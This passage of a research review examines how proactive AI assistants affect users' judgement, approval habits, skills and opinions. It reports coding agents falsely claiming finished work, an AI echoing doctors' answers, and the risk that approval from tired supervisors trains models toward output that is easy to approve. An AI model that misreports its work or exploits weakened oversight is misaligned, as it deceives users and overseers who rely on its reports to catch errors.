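Judging first also gave less protection once those participants saw the AI's wrong rating and could revise their verdict. The share who were correct fell from 66% to 43%. The other group had scored 34% with the AI's rating in front of them, and the difference between 43% and 34% could be due to chance. Of the 74 people who had judged first, 10 finished with the AI's rating and 32 finished on "medium", so at least some gave up the right answer without adopting the AI's.

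A second experiment with 260 people used clearer evidence, and the effect was milder. When witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged first put guilt at 18 out of 100 on average. People who had already seen the AI's wrong rating put it at 28, still closer to innocent than guilty.

Doctors did not score higher overall when they gave their own opinion before seeing an AI's. In a randomised trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 doctors work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial may understate how well doctors do when they give their opinion first, because the researchers saw signs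 that the AI was echoing the doctors' answers when it was supposed to analyse the case independently.

These results are consistent if the best order depends on how often the AI is right. The designer's assistant is right 90% of the time, so seeing its answer first could raise her overall accuracy while making her worse at catching the 10% of answers that are wrong. A study that reports only average accuracy would not show the second effect.

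All these participants knew that AI advice was part of the task. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested something closer to unasked help. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the AI model so that the advice was almost always wrong.

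In one experiment, some of the 853 participants saw AI advice on the screen without asking for it. People without AI declined to answer 35% of the time, and people shown the advice declined 1% of the time. When a right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, the rates were 39% and 7%. The rates were nearly the same in an earlier experiment where people had to request the advice, at 32% and 2% without money at stake and 41% and 8% with it.

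The comparison suggests that unasked advice is no easier to ignore than requested advice, but cannot show that it is harder. People who could ask for advice did so for about five of the six questions, so both groups saw nearly the same amount of it. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* hypothesizes that people judge unasked suggestions with less bias because they have put no effort into a prompt. The comparison does not settle this, because asking about a film takes far less effort than briefing an assistant on a report.

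The advice also raised people's confidence, from about 30 to 76 out of 100 in one experiment, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. At work, saying "I don't know" often means putting a task off until you can ask someone. The designer might have left the invoice until Monday and checked with the client, but a finished draft makes the matter look settled.

Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, raise the same concern about an earlier stage, when someone is still working out what a mass of information means. They argue that an AI's interpretation may direct the person's attention to one possibility before they have looked properly at the others. They cite an earlier finding that colleagues' early insights can have this effect, but offer no data on AI.

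### Mistakes in finished work

An assistant that helps unasked may hand over a complete piece of work, and the user then has to look for faults in something that seems finished, which can be hard. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, about half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

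In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected similar complaints from Reddit. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of 23 kinds of failure. The more serious a failure seemed, the harder people expected it to be to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Part of the explanation may be that people call a failure serious because it is hard to notice.

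Participants who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did participants who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experience makes people more pragmatic. But people can only report the failures they noticed, so those who missed a failure may well have said they never experienced it.

### How approval habits change

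Coding agents also provide the best data on approval steps, because a developer may get dozens of permission requests a day. These requests arrive unasked and interrupt whatever the developer is doing, although the work itself is not anticipatory help, because the developer asked for it.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of its requests to act. Most of the actions are safe, so careful users would also approve most requests. To find out whether people were paying attention, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

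The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. People who click through requests quickly may also reach their fiftieth sooner, which would exaggerate the decline. And Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. Even so, the planted command directly measures whether people catch errors, which an approval rate cannot do.

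People scrutinise an agent's plans much more than its individual commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A plan sets out what the agent would do, and people often have views on that, whereas a single command may mean little to them. If an always-on assistant asks for approval of each email or calendar change, people might say yes as reflexively as they do to commands.

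People can also come to approve AI work more readily over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects during 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

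Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because reviewers who had simply learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who reads every line will also find less to comment on when the code is better. The coding agents received updates during the year, and the study did not measure the quality of their code, so it cannot distinguish growing carelessness from justified trust.

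Of developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest. People who gave agents more freedom also tended to check the agents' requests less. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were no more careful. Of this group, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

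Some experienced users seem to be changing how they supervise AI agents. The Decoder reported on an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. The figure exceeds 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, according to *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the same study. These users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Interrupting may be a better use of their attention than approving every step, but it works only for problems they notice.

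### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents damages people's ability to supervise them.

They argue that people cannot reliably catch an agent's mistakes by looking at the final result, so someone has to follow the work as it happens. That takes attention, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing. But the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it, and the person no longer does the work that kept their knowledge of the task fresh. Bainbridge's irony therefore applies to agents, which can do far more than a plant controller: the more the agent can do, the less prepared its supervisor is for the rare case it gets wrong.

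Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thought.

The evidence is strongest for lapses of attention. It includes decades of research on automation, and the planted commands suggest that the finding also holds for coding agents. The paper's evidence for lasting damage comes from studies of other automated systems and chatbots, and from developers' accounts of their own experience. Whether people lose skills by using AI is a separate question with its own evidence. The feedback loop is an inference, which the paper calls "potential". It is plausible because people can give approval without checking, and that approval is a training signal, but the paper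 does not show the loop happening in a deployed agent.

The slogan also treats using an agent and overseeing it as the same thing. Developers who stop writing code lose practice whether or not they check the agent's code, and careful checking might even preserve some of their skill. To show that oversight itself does harm, researchers would have to compare people who supervise an agent with people who use the same agent without supervising it.

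To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people are supposed to authorise as it works. This is a real difference, but people could still adapt. The experienced Claude Code users who approve less and interrupt more have adapted in some way, though nobody has shown whether they catch more of the errors that matter.

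### When accepting everything makes sense

A user who accepts nearly everything may be behaving sensibly. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that treats reliance as a choice based on effort and benefit. In that research, explanations of an AI's advice reduced over-reliance only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. If checking is slow and seldom finds errors, people have good reason to skip it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored at least as well on average as the doctors who used it, so doctors who accepted its answers unchanged would probably have lost little.

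Suppose that checking each of the designer's 100 suggestions takes one minute, correcting a wrong invoice takes 30, and rewriting a good draft she has rejected takes 5. Checking everything would take 100 minutes, plus 10 for the two good drafts she rejects, and would save 60 by catching two errors. Accepting every suggestion would therefore save her 50 minutes overall. That policy would be reasonable even though she would send all ten wrong invoices, including two that a check would have caught. A way of working can thus be justified even when it includes individual acts of over-reliance.

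Checking would be worth her time if a wrong invoice took three hours to fix, since the two errors she catches would then save 360 minutes. It would also be worthwhile if she got better at checking and caught eight errors instead of two, which would save 240 minutes even at the original 30 minutes each. Someone who checks badly may therefore be right that it isn't worth the time, but only until they find a better way to check.

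High average accuracy is also little reassurance when the user knows something the assistant does not. The assistant may remember invoices better than the designer does but have no access to the phone call. She needs to check for that kind of gap, which might take her five seconds. Someone who sends a phishing email is also deliberately trying to make the assistant commit one particular error, and its accuracy on ordinary invoices is little guide to how often that will work.

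Other people may also depend on the user checking the assistant's work. A company that lets an assistant send payments once an employee approves them presumably wants a person to check them. An employee who approves everything without looking may save time, but the company loses that safeguard.

The case for accepting everything also depends on knowing how often the assistant is wrong, and a user who never checks has no good way to find out. Clients will complain about some errors, but one who has been undercharged may never mention it. The assistant may also get worse after an update, or start handling a kind of job it is bad at. The designer therefore has to keep checking some drafts to know whether she can safely send the rest unchecked.

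## Dependence and the loss of skill

To check a drafted invoice, the designer has to remember what she charges for a logo, which clients like one bill for several jobs, and how soon she usually asks for payment. After two years of drafts from the assistant, she may have forgotten some of this. The most direct way to find out is to switch the assistant off for a month and see how she manages.

A withdrawal test measures how well a person works without the assistant's help after relying on it, and how long they keep trying before they give up. Both measures matter because dependence can mean being unable to do the work or no longer trying.

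Almost everyone works worse without a useful tool, so a drop in performance when the assistant is turned off shows only that it was useful. A person has lost skill if they now do worse without the assistant than they would have done if they had never used it. Researchers can estimate this loss by comparing the unassisted work of people who have used an assistant with that of similar people who haven't or, less reliably, with their own work from before they used it.

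People may do poorly without an assistant for several reasons. A newcomer who has always had one may never have learned to bill clients. An experienced designer may have forgotten how, or may still know how but put it off because it now feels like a job for software. Paying people to do well without help would partly separate these cases, since a reward can restore effort but not a missing skill.

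### Giving up once the help has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three withdrawal tests with paid online participants. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They removed it without warning for the last three problems. Everyone could skip problems, and pay did not depend on correct answers.

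The table shows how each group did on the final three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably inflated. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak solvers with AI could meet that cutoff by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members.

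Liu and colleagues fixed this in the repeat, which began with 667 people, by screening everyone on easy problems before the AI appeared. The gap in solving shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. In the third experiment, which used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, there were clear differences in both solving and skipping. The evidence that people did worse after losing the AI is fairly strong, but the evidence that they gave up sooner is weaker.

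People don't forget how fractions work in fifteen minutes, so these results don't show skills fading. The people without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 problems, which might be enough to explain their better scores. This difference in practice might also explain some of the skipping. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low motivation because there was no penalty for a wrong guess, but someone who has practised less also has more reason to skip.

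They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. People who never work through a hard problem may also not discover that they can. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not test them. Paying participants for correct answers on the last three problems would have helped show whether they were unable to solve them or just unwilling to try.

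In the repeated experiment, 61% of people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They went on to solve 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. People who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had it. Leaving the AI unused could not have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, in ways the easy screening problems missed. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints, so their score doesn't show that hints are harmless.

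### Skills people never learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. All then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives the gap as 17%).

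The people with AI did not save significant time either, although none of them ran out of time on the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI did.

The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of those errors make sense only to someone who understands how Trio works, so fixing them taught programmers about it. The AI group mostly avoided the errors and missed that chance to learn.

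Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant. Four people had it write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Four others kept asking it to check or repair their code, took 31 minutes and scored only 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two people had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result. They scored highest, averaging 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, so the results are weak evidence of how the other programmers would do if told to work the same way.

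In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform where they could record screens. The pilots show how hard it can be to get people to work without AI even for an hour. These people were not necessarily dependent on it, though, since anyone who wants to finish a paid task quickly has a reason to cheat.

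Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, changed how much people used AI by changing how many points they gave up for its help. They analysed 124 people who solved puzzles by putting six objects in order according to five rules. Everyone worked alone at the start and end of the session. During a 20-minute middle phase, one group still had no AI, while the other two could use it to learn where one object belonged. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and the researchers randomly set the deduction for help at 0.1 or 0.18 points.

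People asked for help 6.67 times on average at the lower price and 3.33 times at the higher price. This difference is uncertain because it passes only a lenient statistical test. Across both prices, 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

Once the AI was gone, the three groups were equally accurate, but the low-price group was slower, taking about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 seconds for the high-price group and 92 seconds for the group that never had AI. Because the researchers assigned the price at random, the difference is evidence that cheap help slowed people down later. People who could get AI at the higher price were as quick as those who never had it, so access alone did not slow people down.

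Wu and colleagues put more weight on a different result, a correlation. People improved more if they spent a larger share of the middle phase working alone before asking for help. An extra minute alone, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. The number of requests made no difference once the researchers accounted for initial ability. Thinking before asking may well protect learning, but participants chose when to ask, and those who were picking up the puzzles quickly may not have needed help until later.

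### Skills that fade

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested whether an established skill fades by studying 19 doctors in Poland who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The AI in this study is closer to an always-on assistant than a chatbot is, because it analyzes the live video and marks possible growths without being asked.

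Four centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

This was not a randomised trial, and the AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have differed from the earlier ones.

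Another reason for doubt is that, in the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations where they had AI, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. If AI helped at all, the rate should have risen unless something else was lowering detection. A change in the mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI, though Budzyń and colleagues suggest that frequent use of AI had made the doctors worse without it. The drop in unaided detection remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

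*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since reported a trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 examinations in three stages: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was fully withdrawn. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

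| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors appeared slightly better, but that difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary. If so, it is more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill. A doctor used to the markers may search less carefully on a day without them, and start searching carefully again once they are permanently removed.

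The Norwegian results do not rule out dependence, though. The experienced doctors did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case removing it could not reveal dependence. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed, so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill in that group.

### When people learn with AI

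Some people learn just as well with AI. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) reports that beginners who trained with an AI code generator wrote more correct code during training and then, working without it, did as well as other beginners. A week later they were slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. They also had to modify code by hand during training, so they could not get through the course just by generating code. The two programmers who scored 86% on Shen and Tamkin's quiz chose to do something similar when they asked the AI to explain what it had written.

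There is also weak evidence that training with AI has a lasting benefit in medicine. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better examinations on their own than doctors who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors and relied on past records, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

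A longer experiment with chess students helps to show which kinds of assistance interfere with learning. In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani randomly divided more than 200 students into two groups for 12 weeks of training. Both groups saw automatic alerts when a position contained an important opportunity. The alerts did not reveal the move, and students got feedback only after they had played. One group could also press a button at any time to see the best move. Students with the button improved by 30%, and those without it by 64%.

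Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that the students with the button knew they were relying on it too much, but their use rose from about five requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last. They also played 24% fewer training games, so some of the lost learning may have come from practising less. Many said that using the button made success less satisfying. More motivated students lost less learning, but strong players were as vulnerable as beginners.

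The harm came mainly from requests about problems that were difficult but within the student's reach. Getting the answer to a trivial problem, or to one far beyond the student's ability, had little effect. This suggests that help with a tax form the designer could never have completed alone does her little harm, but help with a price negotiation she could have handled after some thought may do more.

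### When help arrives unasked

Most of these experiments tested help that people had to ask for. To ask, people have to realise they are stuck and decide what they want to know. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants reread the instructions and spent several minutes composing a single question. Shen and Tamkin think this effort may have helped the participants learn, and expect a greater loss of skill with tools that help without being asked.

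Anticipatory help could remove even more of the work. In the puzzle experiment, people decided how long to think before asking for help, but an always-on assistant largely removes that choice. If it drafts a reply before the designer has opened the email, she has no time to think about the problem before help arrives.

On the other hand, people are often bad at knowing when to ask for help. Education researchers describe students who avoid help they need and others who use hints instead of thinking. Software that decides when to offer help could, in principle, time it better than either group does.

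*Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) tested this with software that teaches students to write logical proofs. It used earlier students' solutions to judge whether each step led towards a short proof. A student on a good path needed no help, even if they were slow. One quick step in a poor direction counted as a reasonable guess, but a second in a row suggested that the student was lost. The researchers trained a model to predict such trouble before each step, and when it did, the software showed part of the next step as a hint.

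All the students could ask for hints, but only one group also received these predicted hints. On a later test, that group wrote shorter proofs in less time. Unasked help can therefore improve what people can do alone. But this software was built to teach, and it could learn to recognize when students were struggling from years of their proofs. The designer would probably soon stop using an office assistant that completed only half of an invoice so that she could learn to do the rest.

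In the chess experiment, the unasked alerts only pointed to an opportunity, while the button gave the answer on request. The experiment therefore cannot show that unasked help is safer than requested help, because it does not separate the effect of who starts the help from the effect of how much the help gives away. An always-on assistant that drafts an invoice gives a complete answer without being asked, and neither group of chess students had that kind of help.

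An assistant could work like the chess alerts and tell the designer only that a client may be waiting for a bill. She would still write the invoice, and so keep that skill, but she would get less practice at noticing that one was missing. Most withdrawal tests would not detect this loss, because the researchers give participants each problem, such as a fraction on a screen, and participants don't have to notice for themselves that there is something to solve.

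A test suited to always-on assistants would require the person to notice what needs doing. Researchers could switch off a designer's AI assistant for a month, give her no list of what to look for, and count the bills she forgot. They would compare her with designers who had never used one. The colonoscopy studies come closest because doctors have to spot polyps themselves, but the results of those studies conflict. Nobody appears to have published such a test of Muse, Dots or Duet.

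### The calculator objection

Even if a test found a loss of skill, it might not matter. Few adults can still do long division quickly, and hardly anyone thinks calculators have harmed them. If an assistant reliably handles invoices, it may be sensible to forget how to write one, because memory is limited.

Liu and colleagues reply that fractions are a foundation for algebra, so children who never master them cannot go on to harder mathematics. This is a good reason to be careful with AI in schools. The argument applies less to a 45-year-old who learned billing 20 years ago and isn't using it as a step towards anything else.

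The comparison with calculators is also weaker because an always-on assistant helps to choose which jobs need doing, while a calculator only works out the sum its owner has chosen. Calculators are cheap, work without a connection and almost never make mistakes. If an assistant becomes too expensive, loses its connection or makes a mistake, people may need skills they no longer have.

Outages, the most obvious example, are a fairly weak reason to stay in practice for ordinary office work. Suppose the assistant saves the designer two hours a week, or about 100 hours a year, and is unavailable for one week. If she is out of practice, that week's billing might take her six hours instead of two. The extra four hours are far less than she saves over the year. For a power plant operator who has only minutes to take over, the loss of skill can outweigh the time saved.

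People also need some skill to check the assistant's work. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging, the skill programmers need when AI-written code goes wrong. But checking often takes less skill than doing the whole job. The designer can check an invoice without remembering how to lay one out, as long as she remembers the phone call. Software may also sometimes check better than people do. In Anthropic's study, the paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

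Newcomers have no earlier skill to fall back on. A designer with 20 years' experience can stop writing invoices and still recognise a strange one. Someone who starts work with an assistant may never develop that judgement, especially if the firm gives the assistant the routine jobs on which older colleagues learned. Each firm may save money this way, even if the profession eventually runs short of people who can supervise or teach the work.

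Losing a skill can also weaken a person's bargaining position. Suppose that doing her own billing takes the designer time worth $40 a month while she is in practice, and $150 once she is out of practice. The assistant's maker can then charge her almost $150 a month for that service before she would be better off leaving. Competition would keep the price down only if she could easily switch to another assistant and transfer what the old one has learned about her clients. Employees can face a similar problem when they look for a new job, since another employer is unlikely to pay for skills they no longer have.

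The harm also depends on how quickly a person can relearn the skill. The designer could probably relearn billing in a weekend, so if the assistant's price rose, she could soon go back to doing it herself. She would need much longer to regain her sense of which clients pay late, which mind a reminder and which are in trouble, because she developed it over years of dealing with them herself.

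## Effects on the user's own deliberation

The designer could keep all these skills and still stop deliberating about how to use her time. She might be able to write an invoice, price a logo and tell which clients are in trouble, but no longer ask whether invoices are worth spending her morning on.

Switching the assistant off for a month might not reveal that a user no longer decides what matters on ordinary days, because she can still do so when she has to. People can also lose a skill without deliberating less. A manager who has forgotten how to build a spreadsheet may still think hard about what the figures are for.

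Less deliberation is often fine, since few emails need much thought. It becomes a concern when the assistant makes choices the designer would have wanted to make herself if she had noticed them.

### One morning with a briefing

Suppose her assistant sends a briefing at 8.30, as Duet does every morning. It lists an unpaid invoice, a clash between two meetings, and an email from a restaurant owner who wants a third round of changes to a menu. The assistant has already drafted a reply offering to make the changes for $200. She has dealt with everything on the list by eleven.

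The briefing has influenced what she thinks about by raising some matters and omitting others, which is called agenda-setting. For months she has half intended to enter a competition to redesign a museum's signs, but the assistant has no record of this because she has never written an email about it. All three items on the list deserve attention, but they have taken the time she might have given to the competition.

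The drafted reply can also cause anchoring, where a first figure or draft pulls a person's later judgement towards it. The designer thinks $200 is a little high and changes it to $180. If she had written the reply herself, she might have remembered that she misread the owner's original instructions, and made the changes for free.

Early closure happens when something settles a question before the person has considered the alternatives. This owner has asked for extra changes on every job, and the designer might be better off without him. But a polite reply with a price deals with the email, so she never asks whether to keep him as a client. This differs from anchoring, which distorts her thinking about the price. AI may make early closure more likely, because people's understanding starts out vague and, as Cheng and Houben point out, AI tends to turn this vagueness into definite statements.

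A secretary or a full inbox can also have all these effects. Without the briefing, the designer might have spent the morning answering whichever client wrote last. The assistant displaces her deliberation only if she would have deliberated more, or better, without it.

### Suggestions in mid-sentence

Nobody appears to have published a study of how always-on assistants at work affect their users' deliberation. The closest evidence comes from software that offers to continue people's sentences without being asked. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write a short post about social media's impact on society. When a writer paused for about two seconds, a language model suggested what to write next. The researchers had told the model to favour one side, for or against social media. Straight after each session, they replayed it and asked the writer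 what he or she had been thinking at each point.

The suggestions often arrived while people were still working out what to say. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. Many accepted text simply because they did not disagree with it. One writer had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". The writer seems to have stopped deliberating too early, after checking that the points were true but before considering whether they were the right ones to make.

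People who edited the suggestions often kept the underlying idea, as anchoring would predict. Even rejected suggestions could influence what people wrote about. Two writers disliked the view the assistant suggested so much that they argued against it, so they still wrote about the subject it had raised.

Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 recorded sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question. Seeing at least one suggestion about a topic multiplied the odds that a person wrote about it by 3.97. When the researchers counted only words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

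These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence because the model continued whatever the person was writing. Someone already writing about addiction would tend to get suggestions about addiction. The comparison between groups is more convincing because the groups had different assistants. People with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections, while those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text its users produced.

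### Do the writer's opinions change?

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 1,506 people that examined what they wrote and their opinions afterwards. People with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it as people who wrote without AI, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the assistant's opinion.

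*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. The final version appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. Participants' opinions moved towards the AI's position by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants did not realise the suggestions were biased.

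Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the biased suggestions also shifted people's opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think people partly persuade themselves when they write the biased view. This may be right, but Scientific American reports that opinions also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text. Perhaps these people still wrote about the topics the AI had raised, as some of Bhat and colleagues' participants did.

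The researchers, including Mor Naaman, tried warning people about the bias before they wrote and telling them about it afterwards, but neither significantly reduced the shift. The study could have missed a small benefit, but a notice that the assistant may be biased is evidently weak protection.

These experiments used deliberately slanted models and measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they don't show how much an ordinary work assistant would change people's opinions or how long the change would last. The relevant opinions at work are also more mundane, such as how far to accommodate a difficult client. An assistant that always drafts accommodating replies might influence the designer in the same way, making her more accommodating than she wants to be, but nobody seems to have tested this.

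### What workers report about their own thinking

The best-known workplace study of this question is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI for work at least once a week. Nearly all used ChatGPT, so the survey mostly covers help that people asked for. Participants described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically about each and whether AI had changed the effort involved.

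Surveyed workers who used AI reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks. They usually said that AI reduced the effort of thinking, ranging from 55% of the time for evaluating work to 79% for understanding and organising information. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do a task, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability.

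Trusting AI may make people think less, or people may trust AI most with tasks that need little thought, such as tidying up the minutes of a meeting. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it recorded answers about trust and thinking at the same time.

Only six of the 319 people described forming a goal as part of their critical thinking, while 125 described checking the AI's output against objective criteria and 114 described checking it against other sources. This could be a troubling sign for deliberation, because people check an answer after they have decided what to ask. But Lee and colleagues had introduced critical thinking with examples such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code, which probably encouraged people to write about checking. Participants may also have settled their goals before they opened ChatGPT and not thought of this as part of using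 it.

Self-reports are useful for learning how work feels and why people work the way they do. One sales representative, who risked losing their job if they missed a daily quota, said they did not "have much room to ponder over the result", a reason that measuring brain activity would not have revealed. But self-reports are a poor measure of how much someone thought. Lee and colleagues found that some participants confused putting less effort into the task with putting less effort into thinking critically about it.

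Users are even worse at detecting an assistant's influence on which options they consider, because they cannot report an option that never occurred to them. Participants in Bhat and colleagues' study generally felt in full control. One denied being influenced by the AI, reasoning that they had rejected some of its suggestions.

### Letting the AI judge

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team of Anthropic and academic researchers, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for the risk that the user would adopt false beliefs, let the AI make their value judgements, or hand over actions that ought to express their own values.

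The study mostly measured the risk of harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had drafted.

| What the user may hand over | Example of a severe case | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 48 per 100,000 conversations |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
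| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI | 18 per 100,000 conversations |

Severe risk was rare. The most common kind, risk to people's beliefs, appeared in 76 of every 100,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. This is fairly reassuring about routine office work, but careers were the second most common subject, after personal relationships, in conversations where people risked letting the assistant decide their actions.

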